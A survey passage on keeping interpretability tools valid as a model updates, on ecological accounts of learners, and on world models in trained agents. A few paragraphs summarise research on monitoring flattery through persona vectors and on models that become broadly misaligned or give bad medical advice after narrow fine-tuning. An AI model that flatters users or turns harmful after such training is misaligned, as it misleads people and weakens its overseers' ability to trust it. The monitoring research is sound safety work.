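A sparse autoencoder fitted to a model before an update often still describes the model's activations afterward. Tsatsos cites a 2024 test in which Connor Kissane and colleagues replaced the activations in a Mistral-7B chat model with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The chat model kept 98.85% of its performance at predicting the next word with an autoencoder fitted to the base model, and 99.01% with one fitted to the chat model. On a small Gemma model, however, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed activations poorly.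 *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested an instruction-tuned model that writes by filling in masked words, and found that autoencoders fitted before and after the tuning worked almost equally well except at the deepest layer.

The kind of update matters as well as its size. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) removed half the weights of a Gemma 3 model in two ways and reused the official autoencoder on each pruned version. The share of variance the autoencoder failed to explain rose from 1.1% to 2.4% after pruning with a method called Wanda, but to 7.7% after removing the smallest weights.

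A feature's label may no longer be accurate even if the autoencoder still reconstructs activations well. Tsatsos also cites Galichin and colleagues, who found that old features stayed relevant in chat models but activated in different patterns. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses one fixed autoencoder to read every checkpoint and subtracts each feature's average activation at the start from its average at the end. If the refund feature's average falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the sorter may have suppressed it, but the same drop could occur if the sorter's direction for refunds had turned by about 76 degrees.

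A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and transferred them between related versions of a model. The transferred vectors often gave roughly 30% to 70% of the improvement that a model got from its own vector. A steering vector can therefore remain useful in another version of a model without having the same effect.

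Circuits are harder to carry over to an updated model. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out some behaviour. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compared circuits at successive checkpoints and found that connections changed two to three times as much as components. A list of a circuit's components may therefore stay accurate for longer than an explanation of how they work together.

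Searching for the circuit again can also give a different result when the model hasn't changed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) searched for one circuit in GPT-2 small 330 times with varied settings. Of the 464 connections that appeared at least once, only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the results. Before attributing a new circuit to last night's training, the investigators need to know how much their results vary when they repeat the search on yesterday's weights.

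### Tracking character with persona vectors

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits such as a tendency to flatter. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can extract one from just a written description of the trait. Developers can then monitor readings along that direction as the model changes.

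Developers can also examine training data before using it. Suppose an office has an assistant that drafts replies to customers. For one message, the draft in the training data scores 0.7 along the flattery vector, and the assistant's own draft would have scored 0.2. The difference of 0.5 suggests that training on this example would make the assistant more flattering. Unlike a probe fitted to finished weights, this measurement uses the data the model is about to receive.

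*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad example. It takes seven trait directions from the original model, measures them at each checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts, and uses the changes to predict how misaligned the model has become.

These directions can also rotate. If the flattery direction rotates by 60 degrees, the old vector will register only half of any increase in flattery. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) repeatedly extracted the vectors throughout the initial training of two model families. The vectors drifted early and stabilised later, which is mildly reassuring for small updates to a finished model.

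### Reading the difference between two versions

Researchers who already understand a model might need to explain only what an update changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a change reveals about the training that caused it, using 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave bad advice on subjects such as medicine, six played a game about a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

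For each model, they ran 10,000 web texts unrelated to its fine-tuning through the versions before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into related words. They also added the averages to the model's activations to exaggerate what it had learned. For the cat-loving model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

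A language-model agent then tried to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With these results and five exchanges with the models, it identified the broad purpose for 91% of them but gave a detailed and largely correct account for only 30%. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the broad purpose for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

The traces came from training on one subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, no agent reliably identified even the broad purpose of the training. An office that replays old data to prevent forgetting may therefore make its nightly updates harder to interpret.

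### Three policies for a system that updates every day

The easiest policy is to keep the old tools. The office would store about 1,000 harmless messages, read them every morning, and reset any alarm threshold that had drifted. Shire and Kim tested a similar check, which estimates the new false-alarm rate from stored prompts. It caught 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on AUC. But the old tools still miss anything they weren't built to find, such as a new feature for exchanges.

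The office can keep them working longer with a linear translation like the one Filus and colleagues used, fitted by running the same unlabelled messages through both versions. In Duan's tests, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though Duan counted a case as repaired if it regained half its lost AUC or its AUC exceeded 0.70. Shire and Kim found that one standard way of fitting the translation left the false-alarm rate well off target in every group of tests, so the office would still need to check the threshold.

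Refitting a probe takes only a few hundred labelled messages, but refitting an autoencoder takes much more data. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) describes 25 million tokens as a few percent of a typical training budget. If "a few percent" means 5%, a full fit takes 500 million tokens, and daily refits take more than 180 billion a year.

Refitting a probe can also hide change. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) points out that a newly trained probe measures what someone can recover from a network, and can't distinguish an unchanged representation from one that has moved. The investigators could refit the probe every morning and get an excellent reading without noticing that the representation had moved, or that the sorter had stopped using it.

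Explaining only the difference between yesterday's model and today's requires a copy of yesterday's weights and a set of texts to run through both. This approach suits a night of training on one new product, but it may reveal nothing after a night of training on mixed corrections. It also relies on yesterday's explanation being right, so anything the investigators miss one day remains unexplained the next.

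For most offices, the evidence favours reusing probes with a daily threshold check, refitting them when the check finds a problem, and comparing versions after unusual updates. These offices would still need the intervention test for the features they care about most.

### Hundreds of small updates

Most of these results compare a model before and after one substantial training run. A long series of small updates could have very different effects. If the refund arrow turns by 1 degree a night, always in the same direction, the probe's reading falls by at most 0.02 each night, but it reaches 0.87 after 30 nights and 0 after 90. If each turn is in a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, the turns accumulate much more slowly, and the reading is still about 0.99 after 90 nights and 0.95 after a year.

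The length of an update is not a reliable guide to its effect. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on safety data, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target after 25 steps and 10 times its target after 100. When they used general instructions instead, the rate stayed below twice the target at both lengths.

Later stages of ordinary post-training tend to do less damage than the first. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the direction of a probe differed by about 44 degrees between the base and post-trained versions of an Olmo model with 7 billion weights, but by less than 4 degrees among the post-trained versions. Shire and Kim likewise found that false-alarm rates after four later stages in two model families were 0.78 to 1.06 times their previous values. But each series has only a few stages, all designed to refine the same assistant.

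*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes decayed much faster in models that were still training. Their accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. The information remained in the models, and a linear translation restored the readings in all nine cases. Rotation accounted for only about half the drift, so correcting for it alone would not have been enough.

The closest evidence on a series of different tasks comes from image networks. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) found that replay preserved performance on old tasks while the internal representation kept drifting, just as the sorter could keep its skill while the refund arrow turned. Penalising changes to the representation reduced the drift, but the network then learned new tasks less well. *From Weights to Features* (2026) proposes a similar penalty for language models,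 applied to the features of an autoencoder fitted to the original model. This might make explanations last longer, but limit the learning that the updates were meant to provide.

Nobody appears to have tested one unchanged probe through hundreds of updates to a language model learning from ordinary use. Until someone does, the office can't know whether its refund probe will keep working for three months or several years.

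## The case for explaining a learning machine together with its environment

A probe can go out of date after one night of training, but some of the facts that explain the message sorter's behaviour are outside its weights. If the clerks always move refund requests to billing, a sorter that learns from their corrections will probably learn to send them there too, however its internal representation of refunds changes. People who favour an ecological framing think an explanation of a learner should include facts like these from the start.

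Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave the best-known illustration in 1969, an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe, but the ant itself may be simple, because most of the twists come from the shape of the beach. Suppose the ant walks north and steps east whenever a stone blocks its way. It will walk straight on an empty beach and zigzag on a stony one. Someone who saw only the zigzag might think the ant had an elaborate plan.

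Predicting the path requires both the rule and a map of the stones, since an ant that stepped west would take a different route. Simon thought that people's behaviour, like the ant's, looks complicated largely because their surroundings are. He suggested treating a person's stored memories as part of the environment, which would make an agent's playbook of notes part of its environment too. But he never denied that people think with internal symbols, and he spent much of his career writing programs that did the same.

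### Gibson on affordances and information

The psychologist James Gibson went further and argued that animals perceive their surroundings in terms of affordances, the possibilities for action that an environment offers to an agent with a given body and skills. A step 40 cm high affords climbing to an adult but not to a baby. *Rediscovering Affordance* (Liao, Todi and colleagues, 2022) describes two later accounts of affordances. Michael Turvey treats them as dispositions of the environment, as fragility is a disposition of glass, while Anthony Chemero treats them as relations between an animal and its environment. On either account, we can't list a staircase's affordances without specifying who might climb it.

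Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances directly, without first building a model of the scene. This requires enough information to reach them from outside. He used "information" to mean structure in the light, sound or chemicals around an animal, not signals in its nerves. For example, when a person walks forward, everything in view streams outward from the point she is heading for, and when she walks backward, it streams inward. These patterns of optic flow stay the same whatever the colours, shapes and lighting, and Gibson called such constant features invariants.

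*Debt-free intelligence*, by Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues, gives an example of another invariant, which concerns height. On flat ground, the horizon crosses every object at the height of the observer's eyes. If a quarter of a tree is below the horizon, the tree is four times as tall as the observer's eye level. An observer whose eyes are 1.5 m above the ground can therefore tell that the tree is 6 m tall without knowing how far away it is.

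The most famous invariant tells an observer how soon something will arrive. A ball of width s at distance d takes up an angle of about θ = s/d in the field of view, measured in radians. If it approaches at a steady speed v, that angle grows at a rate of sv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

(s/d) / (sv/d²) = d/v

which is the time left before contact. A ball 0.2 m wide, 20 m away and approaching at 10 m/s subtends 0.01 radians and grows by 0.005 radians per second. The ratio is 2 seconds, and the observer can get it without estimating the ball's size, distance or speed. A second later, the angle is 0.02 and the rate is 0.02 per second, so the ratio is 1 second. Ecological psychologists call this ratio tau.

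Tau gives the correct arrival time only if the speed is steady. If the ball gains 2 m/s every second, it arrives after about 1.7 seconds, not 2. And even if tau is available in the light, people may not use it. Faries and Raja, in *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, cite many studies in which observers seemed to use tau to control their actions. But the psychologist Patricia DeLucia reported in 1991 that observers often expected a large, distant object to arrive before a small, near one that would have arrived first, a mistake they would not have made if they had relied on tau alone.

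### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In 1981, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that the theory of direct perception explains nothing by saying that animals "pick up information" unless it limits what they can pick up. Without a limit, any act of recognition can be explained this way. For example, one could say that a clerk recognises a complaint by picking up the property of being a complaint. The obvious limit is that eyes respond only to properties of light. But the light a ball reflects is only correlated with the ball, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that an animal can exploit the correlation only by representing it and inferring the ball from the light. They concluded that direct perception is either an empty idea or a form of inference.

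Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace replied the same year that natural laws supply the missing limit. An animal can pick up a property only if, in the animal's normal surroundings, that property lawfully produces a distinctive pattern in light, sound or some other form of energy. An animal whose body responds to the pattern doesn't need to infer anything. For example, a flatfish hidden under sand gives off a weak electric field, and a shark that bites at such fields will usually get a meal. Experimenters have fooled sharks with buried electrodes, but these aren't part of a shark's normal surroundings.

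This reply works well for tau, which follows from geometry, and experimenters can check whether an animal's actions depend on it. It is much weaker for the clerk, because the word "broken" is connected with the repairs department only by customers' habits, not by a natural law. Those habits can change, as the office found when customers began to write about broken links. The reply also depends heavily on what counts as normal surroundings, because a theorist could excuse any error by calling the situation abnormal. The objection therefore still counts against ecological accounts of machines that work with language, unless customs can serve the purpose that laws serve in the account by Turvey and his colleagues.

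### Machines that rely on their surroundings

In 1987, Philip Agre and David Chapman described a program built along these lines. Pengi played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. It identified things by their current role, such as the bee that was chasing the penguin. If another bee took over the chase, the same rule applied to that bee. A conventional program would instead have kept a record of every bee and block and planned its moves in advance.

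Rodney Brooks built robots from layers that ran at the same time, each linking sensors fairly directly to motors. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander. No part of the robot held a complete map. Rafiee and Sutton quote his slogan, "the world is its own best model". A robot that can look at a chair doesn't need to store the chair's position, and a stored position may be out of date by the time the robot gets there.

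In *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), Agre and Horswill set out to explain why such simple agents succeed. They wanted neither to treat the agent as an isolated black box nor to merge it with its surroundings into one big machine. So they studied the agent's lifeworld, meaning the environment described in terms of the customary activities that go on in it. For example, a nurse can't see germs but can assume that a tongue depressor is clean if it is wrapped in paper and dirty if it is in the bin.

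Their main example is Toast, a program that simulates a short-order cook and stores no plans or memories. They describe an environment as a set of states and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. An egg has five states:

fresh → broken → beaten → cooked → burnt

In each of the first four states, only one action changes the egg: break it, beat it, heat it, or heat it again. The policy for a customer who wants a cooked egg is therefore very short:

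policy(state) = do nothing if the egg is cooked; otherwise, take the one available action

This policy takes three actions on a fresh egg and then stops. No policy would work on a burnt egg. With eggs, the cook has nothing to decide, so it only needs to recognise the egg's state and look up the action. Tools complicate this only slightly, because washing a dirty whisk doesn't change the egg. The cook can wash it whenever necessary and then carry on.

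With several eggs, a cook that picks any unfinished egg at each step might keep starting new ones and never finish any. Agre and Horswill prove that always choosing the leftmost unfinished egg solves this. That egg remains the leftmost unfinished one until it is cooked, so the cook keeps returning to it without having to remember it. In another version, idle eggs stay in the refrigerator, so the cook doesn't have to remember which egg it is working on, because any egg on the counter must be in use. To cook two eggs at once, the cook uses two workspaces and alternates between them.

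This explanation of the cook's success is mostly about eggs, whisks and kitchen customs. It also predicts failures. For example, if somebody leaves a beaten egg on the counter overnight, the cook will heat it in the morning.

Agre and Horswill don't claim that people get through life this way. They think people do a good deal of real thinking, but against a background that makes most decisions easy. They also note that people improvise, as when someone opens a lid with the handle of a spoon. Unlike Gibson, they think perception can be explained in causal terms, and they regard its categories as cultural rather than essentially biological. Treating the categories as cultural makes their approach better suited to an office than one based on natural laws, because custom determines what counts as a refund request.

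### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for ecological framings often combine three different claims:

- Developers should build learners in rich environments.
- People should explain what learners do by referring to their environments.
- Learners have no internal representations.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. A developer could train a robot in a rich simulated world and then explain its behaviour entirely with probes. Simon explained behaviour by its surroundings and still believed in internal symbols. Liao and colleagues accept affordances but explain them by an internal mechanism. In their account, people learn from success and failure which movements work on which objects, then predict what will work on a new one. Their virtual robot, built this way, adapted to unfamiliar controls much as people did, though more slowly.

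Pengi and Brooks's robots show that some tasks don't need a detailed internal model. A trained network may still have one, and finding out requires tests that look for world models inside agents.

The two-weight model shows when the environment is enough to explain what a learner ends up doing. Alternating between tasks A and B brings the weights to (1, −1) from any starting point, so someone who knew the tasks could predict this without looking inside the model. But if the model trains only on B, the result depends on where the weights start, and from (0, 0) they don't move. The environment alone determines the outcome only when its tasks rule out every solution but one. Large networks usually have many solutions that fit the same data, so which one they reach also depends on their histories.

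### Faries and Raja on having the wrong theory

Faries and Raja argue that neural networks are not black boxes by nature, and that they look opaque to cognitive scientists who lack a suitable theory. Their argument has four steps:

1. When scientists use a network as a model of the brain, the way it reaches its results is part of what they need to explain.
2. Most of them try to explain it in terms of computations and representations. This theory puts almost no limit on what a network might compute or represent, so it gives little help with a network of millions of weights. Other scientists use networks without any theory.
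3. Ecological psychology does set limits. For a given perceptual task, it identifies the information that a perceiver detects, such as tau.
4. A network that models the perceiver must therefore be detecting that information, and researchers can ignore the other ways in which its input varies.

The fourth step is the weakest. Suppose a network learns to predict time to contact from videos in which every ball is 0.2 m wide and travels at 10 m/s. Tau is present in every video, but the network could get perfect scores without it by dividing 0.02 by the angle. The two methods come apart only when the balls vary:

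| Ball | Angle (radians) | Growth (radians per second) | Tau (seconds) | 0.02 ÷ angle (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m wide, 20 m away, 10 m/s | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 m wide, 20 m away, 10 m/s | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 m wide, 10 m away, 5 m/s | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 1 |

Faries and Raja apply their conclusion only to networks that model a perceiver, and a network that used the shortcut would not. But then researchers have to find out whether a network is a good model before they can use the theory to infer what it detects. They can draw a useful hypothesis from the theory and use it to choose test videos, but they still have to run the test.

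They suggest choosing training data that contains the relevant information, trying to break the network with specially designed inputs, or checking whether its overall activity follows tau, as others have reported for brain activity. An interpretability researcher could also fit a probe for tau and see whether removing that feature makes the network's predictions worse, so researchers can combine the two approaches.

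As a proof of concept, Faries and Raja cite a 2021 paper by Tsao and Tsao, which proved that the light around an observer contains all the information needed to divide a scene into separate objects. The proof does not show that trained networks use this information, and Faries and Raja accept that their account leaves open how a network would detect it. They also consider only networks used as models of cognition, so extending the argument to the office's message sorter would take further work.

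### Loans of intelligence

Davies-Barton and colleagues begin with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a theorist who calls something in the brain a signal assumes that something else there can read it. Dennett called this taking out a loan of intelligence, because the reader's intelligence still needs explaining.

They think the usual mathematical concept of information assumes knowledge that nobody can explain. In Claude Shannon's theory of 1948, a message with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits. If an office has four departments that are equally likely to get the next message, the word "billing" carries 2 bits. If half of all messages go to billing, the word carries only 1. So the amount of information depends on what the receiver already expects, and the receiver must also know the code.

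If perception works like this, the brain needs four things in advance: a list of what the world might contain, the probability of each item, which patterns of stimulation go with which items, and the code that connects them. It can't acquire these by perceiving, because it would already need them to perceive. Some theorists reply that evolution provided them, but Davies-Barton and colleagues doubt it.

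Autoencoders seem to be a counterexample. An autoencoder learns without labels to copy its input to its output, usually through a middle layer too small to hold the whole input. (Sparse autoencoders are one type.) Suppose every input is a pair whose second number is double the first, such as (1, 2) or (3, 6), and the middle layer has one unit. The network can learn to store the first number, h, and output (h, 2h), which means it has learned the doubling rule without being given it.

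Davies-Barton and colleagues see three possible responses. One is to accept autoencoders as a counterexample to Dennett's argument. Another is to look for hidden loans of intelligence and explain how they were repaid. The third, which they prefer, is to stop describing autoencoders as communication systems and say that their weights become attuned to structure in the data, much as Gibson thought animals become attuned to structure in light.

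They concede that designers build in assumptions, such as that the function to be learned changes smoothly, but they regard these as settings of the machine, not as knowledge it uses. They quote the psychologist William Warren's example of a water beetle larva whose prey floats on the surface of a pond. An eye spot and a tendency to move towards light help the larva find food because light comes from above, and the larva does not have to represent that fact.

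The number pairs only partly support this reading. Another autoencoder could store h = 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers, and also copy every pair that fits the pattern perfectly. But given (3, 3), which breaks the pattern, the first network outputs (3, 6) and the second outputs (1.8, 3.6). The environment explains why the networks agree on familiar pairs, but we need their weights to explain why they disagree on this one.

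Davies-Barton and colleagues draw on an argument by Uri Hasson and others that large networks trained on dense data can handle most new cases by interpolating between old ones. This is less reassuring for a continual learner, because its incoming data can shift beyond the range of anything it has seen. Davies-Barton and colleagues also leave open what a network would be interpolating when it detects tau.

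Even if Dennett's argument defeats the idea that the brain receives coded messages, it doesn't rule out every kind of internal representation. If subtracting the refund arrow stops refund requests from reaching billing, the arrow evidently affects the decision. The next layer of the network "reads" the arrow only by multiplying and adding, so the explanation doesn't have to assume an intelligent reader.

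### What Rafiee and Sutton want from AI

Rafiee and Sutton focus more on building AI than on explaining it. They draw on enactive philosophy, which regards perception as a skilled activity, and recommend that AI researchers adopt four of its ideas.

Rafiee and Sutton want an agent to learn from experience, through continual interaction with its world. They also hold that action and perception are inseparable, since part of seeing is knowing how the view will change when one moves. A system that has only watched videos of traffic lights may predict that red follows yellow. They argue that if the light breaks, this system has no other knowledge to use, because it has learned the sequence but not how anyone could change it. Their other two requirements are embodiment, meaning that an agent's body shapes what it can perceive, and autonomy, meaning that its standards of success come from its own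 need to keep itself going.

They compare several kinds of system on the last point:

| System | How it judges success | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Comparison with labels | People |
| Symbolic planning | Whether preset conditions hold | People |
| Feedback control | Distance from a target at each moment | People |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards over time, including delayed ones | People |
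| Living organism | Whether it can maintain itself | The organism |

Reinforcement learning does best on experience, because the agent collects its own data and evaluates actions by their later consequences. It falls short on the other three. People usually write the reward function, most systems still run perception as a step before action, and researchers treat the body as an implementation detail. Some methods reward an agent for its own learning progress, but Rafiee and Sutton don't think these achieve full autonomy either.

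They acknowledge that they haven't made any of these ideas precise enough to test. For example, self-maintenance in a machine could mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its skills in good order. It is also unclear whether a software agent with tools has a body. They also don't show that a machine needs all four to do useful work. An office would probably prefer a sorter without autonomy in this sense, because the office wants messages to reach the right department whether or not that helps the sorter survive.

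### Choosing the environment instead of the design

The Flowers team's *An ecological approach to Artificial Intelligence* makes a more practical case for rich environments. It proposes that researchers look for the conditions that lead to intelligent behaviour as well as for better learning algorithms. It also describes two simulation studies.

In one simulation, agents evolved in a world with many niches and a changing climate. Each agent's fitness followed a bell curve centered on its preferred condition, with a wider curve meaning more tolerance for other conditions. If a specialist's curve has a standard deviation of 1 and a generalist's has a standard deviation of 2, the specialist's fitness in its preferred condition is 0.40 and the generalist's is 0.20. If conditions then shift by 3 units, the specialist's fitness drops to 0.004 and the generalist's only to 0.065. Adaptability evolved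 when the world had many niches or when its climate varied over time, and restricting competition to agents in the same niche favored it.

The other study gave groups of reinforcement-learning agents a game in which they combined elements to invent new ones. Groups whose agents all shared experiences with one another did worst on all three tasks. Their members ended up exploring the same possibilities, while less connected groups kept more variety. For a learner in a group, the other learners are an important part of the environment.

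The team concludes that there is "no such thing as a generalist agent", because how general an agent is depends on its niche and history. On this view, a sorter that has only handled one product may adapt badly to a second, however large its network. The simulations make this plausible but don't establish it for large networks, since the agents in the first study had their tolerance built in as a number instead of learning it. Language models also handle many tasks that nobody specifically trained them for. The Flowers team could reply that text from much of the internet is an unusually rich environment, but the claim will be hard to test unless someone can measure how rich an environment is before seeing what a learner does in it.

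## Whether behaviour is explained by the inside, the environment or both

Brooks built his robots on the principle that a machine can look at the world instead of storing a model of it. If this works for every kind of task, researchers who look for a world model inside capable agents should often find none. If it works only for some kinds, agents that can do the other kinds should have a world model.

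Researchers' findings depend partly on what they count as a world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use the term loosely, for anything from a learned simulator to a system that generates future observations and actions together. Some researchers mean a record of the current state, such as where the pieces stand on a board. Others mean a predictive model, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every action the agent might take.

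### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model. The proof shows how to recover that model from the agent's choices.

Suppose a delivery robot has to push open a door that opens on 70% of attempts. An investigator who doesn't know this number asks the robot to try the door ten times and offers it two ways to succeed. If the robot turns left first, it succeeds when the door opens at most r times; if it turns right first, it succeeds when the door opens more than r times. With r = 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a competent robot turns right. With r = 7, the chance of more than seven openings is 38%, so it turns left. From this switch, the investigator can infer that the door's probability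 of opening is between about 0.64 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow the range, and the investigator could recover the rest of the robot's model of its environment by asking similar questions about other actions.

The error in a recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate. A δ of 0.1 means that the agent's chance of reaching any such goal is at least 90% of the best possible chance. With that δ, the maximum error for the door is 0.23 when n = 10, 0.07 when n = 100 and 0.02 when n = 1,000. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate probabilities.

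Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of a finite world, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the world's probabilities never change. The last assumption seriously limits the theorem's use for continual learners, which people want because the world changes. At best, the theorem applies to a frozen copy of the learner in a world that stays the same during the test. But the method needs only the agent's choices, so investigators could repeat it after every update without refitting a probe.

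However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step needs no predictive model, even if it is perfect. The office's message sorter is close to being such an agent. It has to identify billing as the most likely department for a message, but it doesn't need to estimate whether the probability is 50% or 95%.

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. In the proof, the agent's first action commits it to one of two options, and it can then do as well as possible by moving at random, so it may plan very little. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states, and the agent can reach one without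 noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also deals with hidden states, but it assumes only good average performance over a range of prediction tasks, and derives what an agent's memory has to keep distinct.

These results refute the claim that looking at the world is enough for every task, but they are consistent with much of what Brooks argued. Agre and Horswill's short-order cook can look at each egg and take the one available action without knowing any probabilities. If someone asked the cook to bet in advance on whether more than seven of ten eggs would break cleanly, looking at the eggs wouldn't be enough. An agent needs a predictive model when it has to commit before seeing the outcome and the best choice depends on the odds.

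### Accurate models of parts of the world

Under the big world hypothesis, no agent could have an accurate model of everything. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent decides from the current state and goal alone, and is anything less than perfect, it will fail arbitrarily badly on some sufficiently long goal. The paper therefore tests an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, such as what happens when the agent pushes a particular door.

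Lu and colleagues had an agent find its way through a maze with 625 positions. It reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they placed both where it had passed their test, but often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper where it had failed. They had built this agent to plan with a map estimated from limited exploration, so the experiment supports their test but doesn't show that trained networks form maps.

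Their test also requires the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate of it, because behaviour alone can be misleading. A robot that always takes the long corridor might have a wrong map that shows the short one as blocked, or it might have an accurate map and plan badly. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs poorly, there is a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. To tell whether an agent's model is right, investigators have to examine the environment as well as the agent.

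### World models and patchworks in trained networks

Most searches inside networks look for a record of the current state. The best-known example involves OthelloGPT, a network with 25 million weights that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), over 99% of its predicted moves are legal, and probes can read the board state from its activations.

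Researchers also changed the activations to check that the network uses this information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how they pushed the representation of an empty square towards "occupied by the current player", and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) likewise found that the network's representation of the opposing pieces steers its decisions.

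*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* searches the same network for neurons that follow rules. For example, a neuron might become active when one square is empty and the next holds an opposing piece. Such rules are compatible with a world model, because a network can first work out the board and then apply many separate rules to it. A world model is harder to attribute to the network when the rules work on familiar inputs but don't fit together into a consistent picture.

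*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) found this difficulty in another Othello network. It used detours, which replace a network's preferred moves with other legal ones, to compare a network trained on championship games with one trained on artificially generated games. The network trained on artificial games continued almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. The artificial games probably included many positions that strong players avoid. In the same paper, language models often solved logic puzzles about seating arrangements despite doing badly on tests of whether they had a coherent model of the possible arrangements.

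A network can also make good predictions without learning what causes the events it predicts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets, then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. If the network had been using something like Newton's law, these examples should have been enough for it to predict forces elsewhere. It predicted the orbits accurately, but the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with a network the size of GPT-2 trained on up to 20 billion tokens.

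This failure doesn't contradict the theorem about general agents, because predicting orbits doesn't require choosing actions to reach varied goals. But agents built on language models do choose actions, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) rates their models of cause and effect as "largely absent". This rating is an assessment of current systems, not an experimental result, and such agents may model some tasks accurately but not others.

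The two Othello networks are good evidence for combining internal and environmental explanations. Both learned to predict moves in the same game, so the game alone can't explain why only one handled detours. The obvious candidate is the difference in the games they were trained on, but researchers have to test the networks themselves to find out what that difference did to each one.

### Four questions about a machine's behaviour

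Researchers can use detours to test a network without looking at its weights. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed a field of research along these lines, in which scientists would study machines in the environments where people use them, much as biologists study animals. They pointed out that companies often keep their code and data secret, and that even someone who has the code may not be able to predict what a machine will do, especially if it changes its own environment.

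They borrowed four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen had used to explain animal behaviour. The office might answer them as follows for the sorter's habit of sending refund requests to billing:

| Question | What it asks | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What produces the behaviour now? | A feature for refund requests raises the score for billing |
| Development | How did this machine acquire it? | Clerks kept moving refund requests to billing |
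| Function | Why do people keep machines that behave this way? | Customers get their money sooner, so the office renews the contract |
| Evolution | What did earlier machines pass on? | The developer adapted a bank's sorter that already separated payment questions |

These answers are compatible. Two investigators who disagree over whether the refund feature or the clerks' corrections explain the habit are answering different questions, the first about mechanism and the second about development. Rahwan and colleagues add that even mechanism depends partly on the environment, since a driverless car's manoeuvres depend on what its sensors can detect on the road.

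The question about function involves causes outside both the weights and the training data. For example, Rahwan and colleagues suggest that people may buy fewer driverless cars that don't put their own passengers first. Such cars would then become rare even if they worked exactly as designed. No probe could find this cause, because it lies in customers' preferences.

They propose studying single machines, groups of machines, and groups that include people. An investigator can compare a single machine's behaviour under different conditions, as with the detours, or give several machines the same task. For groups that include people, they cite experiments in which simple bots helped people coordinate. They think researchers urgently need to study feedback outside the laboratory, where people make decisions with an algorithm's help and those decisions then become its training data.

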